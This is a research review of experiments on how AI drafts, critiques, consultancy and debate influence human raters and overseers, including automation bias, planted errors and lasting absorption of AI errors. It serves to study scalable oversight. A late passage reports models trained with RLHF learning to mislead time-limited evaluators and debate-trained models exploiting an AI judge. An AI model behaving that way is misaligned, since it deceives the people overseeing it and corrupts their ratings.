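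To test for automation bias, the researchers inserted nonsense into some translations and made sure the AI did not highlight it. One sentence about postponing a meeting, for example, ended with "squirrels are never". Translators with AI highlights marked 71 percent of these planted errors, compared with 56 percent for those without. The highlights evidently did not stop them from reading the rest of the text. The translators also changed the highlights as much at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they did not become more passive.

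Translators without AI help scored the damaged version below the original in 86 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for those with AI help. The AI's highlights also appear to have lowered the average score from 81.8 to 76.7. Zouhar and colleagues call the automation bias low, which is reasonable for the error marks but less so for the scores.

Translators accepted 84 percent of the AI's highlights in the document just before a planted error and 73 percent in the document just after one, but in the emissions experiment, early errors had no effect. Perhaps people become more careful only after a mistake they can recognize, and nonsense about squirrels is much easier to recognize than a misapplied accounting rule.

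Highlights cut the time per passage only slightly, from 58 seconds to 52. Translators agreed more with one another, but possibly only because they saw the same highlights. Their ranking of the translation systems matched an earlier expert evaluation about as closely as the unaided ranking did. However, both the highlighting program, which was based on GPT-4, and the translators who used it ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method favors systems built on the same model as the assistant. A laboratory that uses its own model to help people rate that model's answers would face the same problem.

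Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *MQM Re-Annotation* that the method can improve quality. At Google, they gave professional translators existing error marks to revise, without saying where the marks came from. The translators kept more than 80 percent of their own earlier marks unchanged, 62 to 67 percent of another translator's, and about 48 percent of an AI's. When revising the AI's marks, they also marked roughly two new errors for every one the AI had marked. Translators who started with AI marks generally agreed more closely with a reference set of marks than translators who started with none. Other people had produced and revised the reference without AI, so copying the AI could not have raised this agreement directly.

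Riley and colleagues also planted false error marks among genuine human ones. Translators left 13 percent of them unchanged in Chinese–English texts and 25 percent in English–German texts, more than the researchers had expected. A few people accounted for much of this, including one who kept 79 percent. The median translator kept 9 percent in Chinese–English and 14 percent in English–German.

### Why acceptance differs between tasks

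Annotators need a reason to reject a suggestion, and subjective tasks provide few. "Employers" may not be the best label for the Phipps passage, but no fact in the passage conclusively rules it out. The judges of AI answers similarly deferred to the suggestions on "partly supported", the least clearly defined of their three labels. In such cases, it is hard to say whether an adopted label is a mistake. But adopting suggestions reduces the variety of opinion in the labels, which matters if a developer wants to know how people differ in what they find offensive or helpful.

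However, a right answer helps only if annotators can check it. The clearest evidence comes from the emissions experiment, where the same people saw every type of error on the same kind of screen. They could find a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but to find a misapplied rule they had to understand the rule and interpret the table. A highlight in a translation is also easy to check, because it marks only a few words and the original sentence is beside them. Haste would probably do the most harm when a check is possible but slow, such as finding a source for a date, though none of these studies set a strict deadline.

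The annotators' expertise probably matters too. The translators had years of practice, while the crowdworkers had only recently learned an unfamiliar set of labels or accounting rules. But false marks still misled some translators, and the trained judges also moved toward GPT-4o's judgments. No study here gave experts and crowdworkers the same suggestions, so some of the apparent benefit of expertise may come from translations being easier to check. The raters whom Google reportedly asks to judge material outside their knowledge have neither expertise nor easy checks, since they often have to leave the page to verify a claim.

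## AI-written critiques: which flaws reviewers find and which they miss

A critique claims that a flaw exists and draws the reviewer's attention to one part of the output. Suppose a chatbot's summary of an article gets a date wrong and leaves out the main finding. An AI critique points out the wrong date but also falsely claims that the summary misspells a name. The reviewer might record the nonexistent spelling error, or check only the two listed points and miss the omitted finding.

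Experimenters have to measure these two mistakes separately, comparing each with its rate among unaided reviewers, because overall accuracy can rise even if one mistake becomes more common.

### How well reviewers filter critiques

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an OpenAI experiment in which labelers had to list every flaw they could find in a summary, with no time limit. Some worked alone. Others saw eight AI critiques of the summary, minus any duplicates, ranked by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. They could click a button to copy a critique into their list and then edit it.

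Labelers who saw critiques recorded about 50 percent more flaws. They copied most of their entries from the model and edited only 15.3 percent of the copied ones.

To find out whether the extra flaws were real, the researchers used summaries that people had written to contain a flaw that was hard to spot. Labelers found this flaw 45 percent of the time with critiques and 27 percent without. The summary writers also judged the other flaws that labelers reported, and considered 71 percent of them valid when labelers had seen critiques and 73 percent when they had not.

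The labelers were evidently selective. These figures imply that they recorded about 1.4 flaws per misleading summary, although the screen showed up to eight critiques. The ranking may explain some of this selectivity, since a labeler could take the top critique and ignore the rest.

The share of valid entries held steady as the lists of flaws grew, so the number of invalid entries grew too. Valid flaws per misleading summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and invalid ones therefore rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Labelers with critiques found fault with 78 percent of ordinary model-written summaries, compared with 54 percent for labelers without them, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The validity check covered only the misleading summaries, so it is unclear how much of this drop was warranted. The model produced critiques even of perfect summaries.

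McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested critiques of ChatGPT-written code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code, and other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed it for about 50 minutes per task. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did, even though OpenAI had asked the people planting the bugs to choose ones that a critic model sometimes missed.

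Some reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often deleted these comments or left them unchanged, but less often edited them or added their own. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems, though more than the reviews of people who worked alone. Reviewers therefore seem to have removed some of the problems CriticGPT had invented and adopted others.

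In another test, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because the answers CriticGPT criticized were probably worse to begin with. In the other 76 percent of cases, people did not lower the rating substantially, so they did not defer to every critique.

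Both experiments gave reviewers plenty of time and used critics far behind current models. Today's critics probably invent fewer flaws, but the flaws they do invent may be harder to recognize.

A reviewer can also give a correct rating while accepting a false flaw. If a program crashes on empty input and a critique wrongly blames its sorting step, a reviewer who believes the critique will still correctly reject the program. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most experiments on scalable oversight check only whether the judge's verdict is right, and that researchers have paid far less attention to whether the judge found the real error. Their datasets include arguments that reach the correct verdict on a program but misidentify its errors. So far they have used these to test AI models rather than human reviewers. Such a mistake doesn't affect a reward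 model that learns only from the rating, but a developer who trains another critic on the reviewer's written reasons also trains it on the false flaw.

### Critiques of critiques

If checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding one, checking a critique of that claim may be easier still. Researchers call this idea recursive critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 annotators, most of whom had worked full-time labeling data. The annotators answered multiple-choice math and English questions that were too hard for most of them. At the first level of help, they saw two AI answers with their reasoning. The next level also showed two AI critiques of those answers, and the last level added two critiques of those critiques.

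| Annotators' accuracy | Alone | Two AI answers | Plus critiques | Plus critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that recursive critique lets people oversee an AI that outperforms them. Their main evidence is that in 10 of 12 comparisons, annotators were more accurate than the AI output they had just read, by about 4 percentage points on average. Picking one of the two AI outputs at random would only have matched the AI's accuracy, so the annotators added some judgment of their own.

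The table gives weaker evidence that the critiques themselves helped. Most of the improvement came from seeing two AI answers. The percentages are consistent with 64 questions per cell. If so, adding critiques produced 2, 1 and 5 more correct answers in the first three rows and 2 fewer in the last, a net gain of 6 in 256. Adding critiques of critiques then reduced the number of correct answers by one. Chance could easily account for changes this small.

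The method worked better when people wrote all the answers and critiques. In five such tests, people who saw two answers and two critiques of them were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of unaided people that took about the same total effort. The AI models' critiques may have been less useful than the human ones.

The annotators were under little time pressure. Wen and colleagues set a limit of 20 minutes per question but let people spread the time across a batch, and average times in the AI experiment ranged from about 15 to 25 minutes. Average accuracy also doesn't show how often annotators followed a wrong critique.

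### Flaws that the critique leaves out

Developers can make a critic more cautious so that it invents fewer flaws, but it will then also miss more real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug and also more likely to contain invented problems. When Saunders and colleagues' model had to say only whether a summary was flawed, it seemed to pick up problems that its written critiques did not explain, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. Reviewers therefore have to find some flaws themselves.

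In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether reviewers adopt the judgments of a review they are given. They planted 48 flaws in 12 short programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch, a third starting from a ChatGPT review, and a third starting from a review that listed every planted flaw. The researchers had written that last kind of review themselves but presented it as automatically generated.

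| Average per review | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues listed in advance | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Listed issues that the developer kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues that the developer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Total | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |

Developers kept nearly everything in the complete review and somewhat less of ChatGPT's, which again suggests that they filtered what they read. Yet they found a median of 50 percent of the planted flaws both with and without ChatGPT's review, although ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42 percent of those flaws on average. The additional issues in the developers' reviews were mostly minor. In one program, the code for hexadecimal numbers used base 8 instead of 16, and ChatGPT's review did not mention it.

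A simple calculation shows what this could mean. Suppose a critique lists a share ℓ of the real flaws, the reviewer records all of these, and the reviewer finds each unlisted flaw with probability q. The share of flaws found is then

ℓ + (1 − ℓ)q.

With ℓ = 0.42 and a result of 0.50, q is about 0.14, so developers found only about one in seven of the flaws that ChatGPT had missed. Working alone, developers found half of the planted flaws overall. If they would also have found half of the flaws ChatGPT missed, they should have reached 71 percent with its review, and the review lowered their result by 21 percentage points by drawing their attention away from everything else. But if ChatGPT listed only flaws that developers would have noticed anyway, they would have found just 14 percent of the others without it too, and the review did no harm. The actual reduction is probably somewhere between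 zero and 21 points.

The locations of the comments suggest that attention did narrow, and that developers who had the same AI review tended to look in the same places. Individual reviews covered about the same number of lines with and without AI help, but together the 24 unaided reviews commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for the 24 that started from ChatGPT's review.

This overlap matters most when several people check the same output, because a team finds a flaw if any one member does. Under the less favorable assumption above, and if reviewers search independently, three unaided developers would together find 88 percent of the planted flaws (1 − 0.5³). Three who started from ChatGPT's review would find 63 percent, even though a developer working alone would find the same share either way.

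The experiment is too small to show whether ChatGPT's review changes the odds of finding a planted flaw. The regression estimate of its effect is almost exactly zero, but the confidence interval runs from about half the unaided odds to about twice those odds.

In a translation experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, by contrast, translators with AI highlights found more of the planted errors that the AI had not highlighted than translators without them did. Where the AI had highlighted nothing, they marked no errors themselves in 88 percent of passages. It is more likely that few obvious errors remained in those passages than that the translators trusted the lack of highlights, given their success with the planted errors.

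Length may explain the difference from code review. The passages averaged 18 words, so translators could easily read every word, while the programs ran from 75 to 528 lines. A critique probably narrows attention most when the output is too long to check in full. The planted nonsense in the translations was also easier to notice than a wrong number base.

Reviewers may still like having the critique first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a trial at WirelessCar Sweden where developers tried both AI reviews that appeared at the start and AI help they had to request. They generally preferred the reviews at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show which version helped them find more flaws.

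None of these reviewers worked under a strict deadline, so the effect of haste is an inference. Tufano and colleagues found that even the complete review saved developers no time, because they had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. A hurried rater who checks every listed flaw may have no time left to search for others, and one who skips the checks may record invented flaws.

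### Lists of topics and ratings of papers

Two small studies suggest that AI suggestions can narrow people's attention in more open-ended tasks too. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts listed the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two of the experts worked alone and agreed on a combined list of 27 topics. The other two started from a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and ended with 12. They mostly merged or removed GPT-4's topics instead of adding new ones.

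All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4's list had no version of five of these, including "Policing & Surveillance", which the experts strongly defended even though it came up in only about 6 percent of the material. Each group had only two experts and a different set of interviews, so the difference in the length of the lists could easily reflect the people or the material. A shorter list is also not necessarily worse.

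In a second stage, each expert assigned the agreed topics to one interview without help and to another with GPT-4's suggestions. This comparison is stronger because the same people worked under both conditions. With the suggestions, their agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, rose from 0.44 to 0.72. Excluding one expert whose work was interrupted, their average speed rose from 96 to 225 words per minute, which is close to ordinary reading speed and leaves little time to consider topics that GPT-4 did not suggest.

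In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave four people the same ChatGPT critique of a paper that a machine learning conference had rejected. The critique listed strengths and weaknesses but included no rating. The four rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 is just above it. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Only two of the four people who received the critique opened the paper.

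Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored the ratings near the threshold. That is plausible, but the study involved one paper, one critique and four people. The researchers had picked the paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed widely. Such wide disagreement is unusual, so four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without an AI critique. The study had no group of new reviewers who worked unaided, so it can't separate this effect from anchoring.

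When the researchers asked ChatGPT to rate the paper based on its own critique, it gave an 8, so the four people did not simply adopt its opinion. If the critique made people's ratings more alike, it probably did so by giving them all the same strengths and weaknesses to weigh.

All four found the task easier than an ordinary review, and three thought it improved their work. The one who disagreed had opened the paper, and worried that the AI critique might be biased or poorly checked.

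### Red-teamers who start from an AI suggestion

Red-teamers have a similar problem because their job is to find failures that nobody has listed yet. None of the experiments above included red-teamers, so what follows is an inference from code review and the other tasks.

An AI-suggested attack mainly affects where red-teamers look. They can test the suggestion by trying it, so a bad one wastes time but seldom leads to a false report. The larger risk is that they all explore the weaknesses the AI suggested and neglect others, much as developers given the same AI review commented on the same lines. Paying red-teamers only when they break the model, as with the Outlier worker, could add to this risk.

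The usual success counts could hide the problem. Suppose five red-teamers working alone each report four failures, which together cover 12 kinds. With AI suggestions, each reports six failures, but together they cover only eight kinds. The total number of reported failures rises by half, from 20 to 30, but the developer learns of a third fewer kinds.

An AI-suggested severity rating is closer to a label. No quick test shows whether a failure deserves a 3 or a 4 out of 5, and annotators seem most willing to accept suggestions they can't easily check. If the AI rates a kind of failure too low, red-teamers may adopt the rating, and developers may then fix that failure late or not at all. Low ratings could also discourage red-teamers from looking for more failures of that kind.

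A developer could measure both effects by randomly giving suggestions to only some red-teamers, with and without a tight time limit. The developer would count the kinds of failure each group found to see whether the search had narrowed. Experts would rate the same failures without seeing the AI's severity ratings, to help show whether red-teamers had adopted those ratings.

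## AI arguments for an answer: who is persuaded when the AI is wrong

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a spoken promise to sell a house is binding, and a rater without legal training has to decide whether that is right. An AI arguing for the chatbot's answer might cite a rule, apply it to the promise and conclude that the chatbot was correct. The rater can follow every step without knowing whether the rule has an exception for houses.

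### Consultancy, open consultancy and debate

In consultancy, the experimenter assigns a single AI an answer to argue for. In most experiments, the assigned answer is wrong half of the time. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it would have given anyway, so it is wrong only as often as it normally is. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Supporters of debate hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so that the honest side will tend to win.

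Ordinary rating is closest to open consultancy. A rater who reads a chatbot's answer has already seen the model's argument for it, and often has reason to think the model is good.

Debate can look good beside ordinary consultancy partly because the consultant is wrong so often. In the copying model from the section on measurement, copying changes a judge's accuracy by s(a − h), where s is how often the judge copies, a is the consultant's accuracy, and h is the judge's accuracy alone. A judge who is right 60 percent of the time alone and copies half the time falls to 55 percent with a consultant that is right half the time, but rises to 67.5 percent with one that is right three quarters of the time.

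### Questioning the AI

Bowman and colleagues (2022) reported that participants who could talk to an AI model answered hard questions more accurately than either the participants or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that the participants' questioning contributed to this improvement, for example when they asked for specific facts or cross-examined the model about each possible answer.

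In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the transcripts and doubted this explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. In a replication by Bowman's team with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

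That strategy can make the pair more accurate than either partner alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. If a person knows 30 percent of the answers and the model is right on 60 percent of the other questions, the pair will be right on 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 72 percent. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can. The transcripts give no sign that longer questioning helped, but they don't prove that participants used this strategy, since harder questions would also lead to both longer conversations and more errors.

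In the other half of Bowman's study, participants answered questions about long stories, and the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, a shorter conference version of their paper, point out that these participants had five minutes per story, too little time to read it in full. They would have started with few answers of their own.

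Recchia and colleagues then asked 192 people to judge four questions each, most of which few participants could answer alone. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave new estimates. The researchers had taught them the questioning strategies from Bowman's study and told them that the model was usually but not always right. When tested directly beforehand, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

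The average probability that participants gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, significantly below the 75 percent that the model achieved alone, so on average they would have done better by always copying its original answers.

Participants had some ability to tell good answers from bad. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), they moved 1.51 toward the model's answer when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, or 37.5 percent. Given their overall accuracy of 71 percent, this implies they were right about 82 percent of the time when the model was right.

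Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations to see how the participants had succeeded. In 20 of them, the model had changed its answer and argued for the correct one. In another 40, participants had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from its responses, or both. Questioning therefore led people to the right answer in about a fifth of the cases where the model had originally been wrong. It may work less often with newer models, because people can't find contradictions when a model is consistently wrong.

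General reasoning ability was a poor predictor of who would succeed. Accuracy correlated weakly with numeracy (r = 0.25) and with a test of logical deduction (r = 0.15), and did not correlate with a short test of the tendency to question an intuitive answer.

Half of the participants read two short AI arguments, one for each answer, before questioning the model. They moved less toward the model's original answer than the other participants did, multiplying the odds they gave it by about 2.9 instead of 5 (1.07 in log-odds compared with 1.60). Those who read the arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison.

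Reading both arguments did not produce a clear overall gain. Participants who read both were right 73 percent of the time and the others 69 percent, but the two groups' improvement over their own first answers did not differ significantly. Those who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 for the others. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. The arguments had made these participants less confident in the model, which was usually right. With a less accurate model, the same caution could have improved their scores.

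Participants deferred to the AI even though they had no deadline. They spent a median of about seven minutes on each question, and the instructions said that more than ten was fine. Recchia and colleagues suspect that seven minutes may still have been too short for such difficult questions. They did not vary the time, so the experiment does not show whether rushing people would make them defer more.

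### Twenty minutes of research

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to outside sources. They hired 106 freelancers to judge 48 questions each over several weeks, for $17.50 per question. The questions covered surgery, the same two areas of law, and translation into Lojban. For each question, participants stated their first impression, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and stated their confidence again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave a final judgment. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, and participants again knew that it was usually but not always right.

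Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One question about a translation, for example, concerned the exact meaning of a Lojban verb. The questions made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73 percent with them and 74 percent without. In the first of two waves of participants, those who received the questions did slightly worse.

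Research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues plot this rise without stating its size, but their averages allow an estimate of the total shift from the first impression to the final judgment. Participants without the research questions moved 1.17 in log-odds toward the right answer on average. They also moved about 0.72 further toward GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. If w is the average shift toward a wrong answer, then

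0.75(w + 0.72) − 0.25w = 1.17,

and w is about 1.26. A shift of that size would take someone from 50 percent confidence in a wrong answer to 78 percent. The same calculation gives 1.25 for participants with the research questions, which fits the researchers' finding that both groups moved equally far toward wrong answers.

Some participants described how this happened. One found nothing that "specifically disputed" the AI's answer and took this as a reason to accept it. Another said they had come nowhere near an answer and leaned toward the AI's because "more often than not, AI is correct".

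Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports one's existing beliefs. However, people can be right to become more confident after searching for errors and finding none. Suppose a person gives the AI's answer a 75 percent chance of being right, and their research never casts doubt on a right answer. If the research would expose half of all wrong answers, finding nothing should raise their confidence to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5), or 86 percent. If it would expose only one wrong answer in ten, their confidence should rise to just 77 percent. Participants may have greatly overestimated how likely they were to notice an error in an unfamiliar field.

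When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39 percent of its research questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, and only 55 percent even among those it had labeled high priority. A participant could look up several true but irrelevant points, find that each agreed with the AI, and feel that they had checked the answer thoroughly.

Participants in the second wave also became more confident in wrong answers, even though they could earn an extra $15 for most of the questions they answered correctly. They could research for longer than 20 minutes, but few did.

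A separate group of ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers and were right 73 percent of the time, about as often as the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten were more accurate than any of the 106, at 90 and 88 percent, while two others scored 50 and 58 percent. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and they were not part of the random assignment. But if the result holds up, seeing GPT-4's answers, which were right three quarters of the time, did not make people more accurate.

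### When a second AI argues the opposite

Several experiments suggest that judges do better when they hear both sides (debate) than when they hear only one (consultancy). In a study by Khan and colleagues (2024), AI consultants argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which lowered the judges' accuracy. Debate helped the human judges substantially. An earlier study by Michael and colleagues (2023) also found that debate worked better than consultancy. In both studies, the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see, so part of the benefit may have come from learning what the text said.

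These experiments did not examine judges who begin with an opinion, as judges often do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptical of the scientific consensus. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Each person gave a first answer and then took part in either a debate or a consultancy session with GPT-4o, in which they could ask questions. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes.

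Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, with almost identical gains for mainstream judges and skeptics. Consultancy barely changed overall accuracy (61.4 to 60.0 percent), but accuracy fell from 63.4 to about 56 percent among mainstream judges and rose from 59.3 to 64.3 percent among skeptics.

The consultancy sessions show in detail which judges changed their minds. The table gives the share of sessions in which the judge's final answer was right.

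| First answer and consultant's side | All judges | Mainstream | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge right, consultant right | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| Judge right, consultant wrong | 49% | 40% | 61% |
| Judge wrong, consultant right | 75% | 78% | 72% |
| Judge wrong, consultant wrong | 19% | 9% | 28% |

When a wrong consultant contradicted a judge who had been right, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time. Relative AI reliance was 0.75 and relative self-reliance was 0.49 (both ratios are defined in the section on measurement). Their sum, 1.24, is above 1, so judges could tell right consultants from wrong ones to some extent. The sum was 1.33 for skeptics and 1.17 for mainstream judges.

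Mainstream judges were therefore easier to mislead. They abandoned a right answer in 60 percent of these cases, compared with 39 percent for skeptics. Perhaps people who distrust official sources are also warier of an authoritative AI, much as people skeptical of AI accepted fewer wrong figures in the emissions experiment. Rahman and colleagues did not test this explanation. Each percentage is based on fewer than 80 sessions, and each person contributed several.

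*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them. The researchers balanced each group so that about half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Debaters wrote at most 100 words per turn over three rounds.

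Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among the 92 people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among the 80 who talked to a consultant. But consultancy raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. A developer who used confidence to judge the quality of ratings would have preferred consultancy, even though it did not improve accuracy.

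Debate outperformed consultancy mainly because fewer people abandoned right answers. The reported percentages imply that 4 of the 38 people who began with the right answer abandoned it after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 after consultancy. People corrected wrong answers at similar rates, 19 of 54 after debate and 16 of 39 after consultancy. In Rahman and colleagues' study, mainstream judges also abandoned fewer of their right answers after debate (about 13 percent) than after consultancy (36 percent), and the two methods did not differ significantly in how often judges corrected wrong answers.

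The groups in Carro's experiment were small and began at different levels of accuracy, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. Both experiments also assigned each consultant a side, which made consultancy easy to beat. The rise in accuracy from before to after the debate is better evidence that debate helped.

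Open consultancy is a harder test, and Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which another method had beaten it with human judges and a leading model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared it with debate, using AI judges. One model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it, and in debate a second model could agree or object. Adding the second model helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly because judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points.

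In the two pairings that showed no benefit, the second model was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions. The judges in those pairings also checked the solution less often once they had an objection to read, and summarized the objection as if it were testimony. A hurried human rater could easily do the same. Later rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a single independent critique may provide most of the benefit of a debate with much less to read. It is unknown whether that holds for human raters. The section on interface designs covers Google DeepMind's test of a debate display with its own raters.

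### Judges who cannot read everything

Two studies by Parrish and colleagues (2022) partly test whether arguments strongly affect judges who lack the time to read the material, as we would expect if haste alone made people easy to persuade. People who knew a long story wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it, and judges with limited time chose between the answers. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, even when the second study added a round of counterarguments.

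This result counts against the hope that a good argument will persuade a hurried judge because it is true, but it doesn't show that the judges resisted persuasion. They may have ignored the arguments, or the two sides may have persuaded them about equally often, which would leave average accuracy unchanged. An unopposed argument for a wrong answer could still do considerable harm.

Differences in how easily judges could check what they read may explain the contrast with Khan's and Michael's experiments, which also used questions about long texts. Debaters in experiments of this kind can often cite quotations that the system has verified against the text. A judge can see at a glance that such a quotation is real, although it may still be misleading out of context. Checking an unsupported claim about a story takes much longer. The experiments also differed in who wrote the arguments and how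 many rounds the judges read, so ease of checking is only one possible explanation.

A persuasive wrong answer has further consequences if developers train models on the judge's approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that training on an imperfect reward made models better at convincing human evaluators with limited time, even when the models were wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, approval of wrong answers rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward was largely responsible. Later work on training through debate has had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues' review, a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues found that models trained through debate exploited flaws in the reward less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. In another experiment, by Wells and colleagues, debate training improved accuracy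 in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge's weaknesses.

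## Whether overseers' own opinions change, or only their answers

In the debate and consultancy experiments, judges gave their final answers soon after hearing from the AI. Those answers show that the AI influenced them, but not whether they adopted its view and would have answered the same way a month later.

### The test for absorption

Suppose three raters each label a sentence "Accurate" because an AI draft does, though each would have chosen "Inaccurate" alone. One has no opinion and wants to move on. Another still thinks the sentence is wrong but expects reviewers to side with the AI. The third now believes the sentence. All three labels are the same, so the dataset doesn't show which rater adopted the AI's view. Confidence ratings don't show this either. People felt more confident after AI help in the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Schroeder and colleagues, but they may have been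 confident in the AI rather than in their own opinions.

To test for absorption, a researcher takes the drafts away, waits, and asks the raters to judge again. A comparison group that never saw the drafts does the same task at the same time, which allows for practice and fatigue. New items of the same kind work better than repeated ones, because raters may simply remember their earlier answers. If we count only the kind of error the AI makes, the share of its influence that remains is

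(errors afterwards − unaided errors afterwards) / (errors with the AI − unaided errors at that stage).

Zero means that only people's answers changed, and 1 means that the influence lasted in full. The result depends on the length of the wait, since an influence that lasts five minutes may be gone in a month.

### Errors that people repeated without the AI

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) applied this test to a simulated medical task. Participants looked at images of dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. They knew the rule, which for some was that a majority of dark cells meant disease. A fictitious AI labeled every image correctly except those with 40 percent dark cells, which it always got wrong. Participants classified 60 images with or without these labels and then 25 more with no labels.

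The researchers repeated the procedure in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), but this time the AI mislabeled images with 60 percent dark cells. They told some participants beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives error rates from one experiment in each paper, on the type of image the AI mislabeled.

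| | First stage | Second stage, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: AI in the first stage | 35% | 18% |
| 2023: no AI in either stage | 6% | 5% |
| 2026: AI in the first stage, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 2026: AI in the first stage, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| 2026: no AI in either stage | 4% | 6% |

By the formula above, 45 percent of the AI's influence remained in the 2023 experiment. In the 2026 experiment, 58 percent remained among people who were not warned and 32 percent among those who were.

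Participants may have repeated the errors because they had stopped looking carefully while the AI was helping and needed time to start again. In *Borrowed or kept?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar short-term effect. They told some people to write an essay using an AI's text with minimal changes. 15 to 20 minutes later, these people wrote a second essay on a different topic without AI. They scored 0.38 points lower for reasoning on a seven-point scale than people who had never had AI help. People who had to write down their own position before using the AI did not score lower. Because the topic changed, the AI's opinion on the first one can't explain the result. An overseer's unaided work could therefore get worse after AI help even if they had absorbed none of the AI's views.

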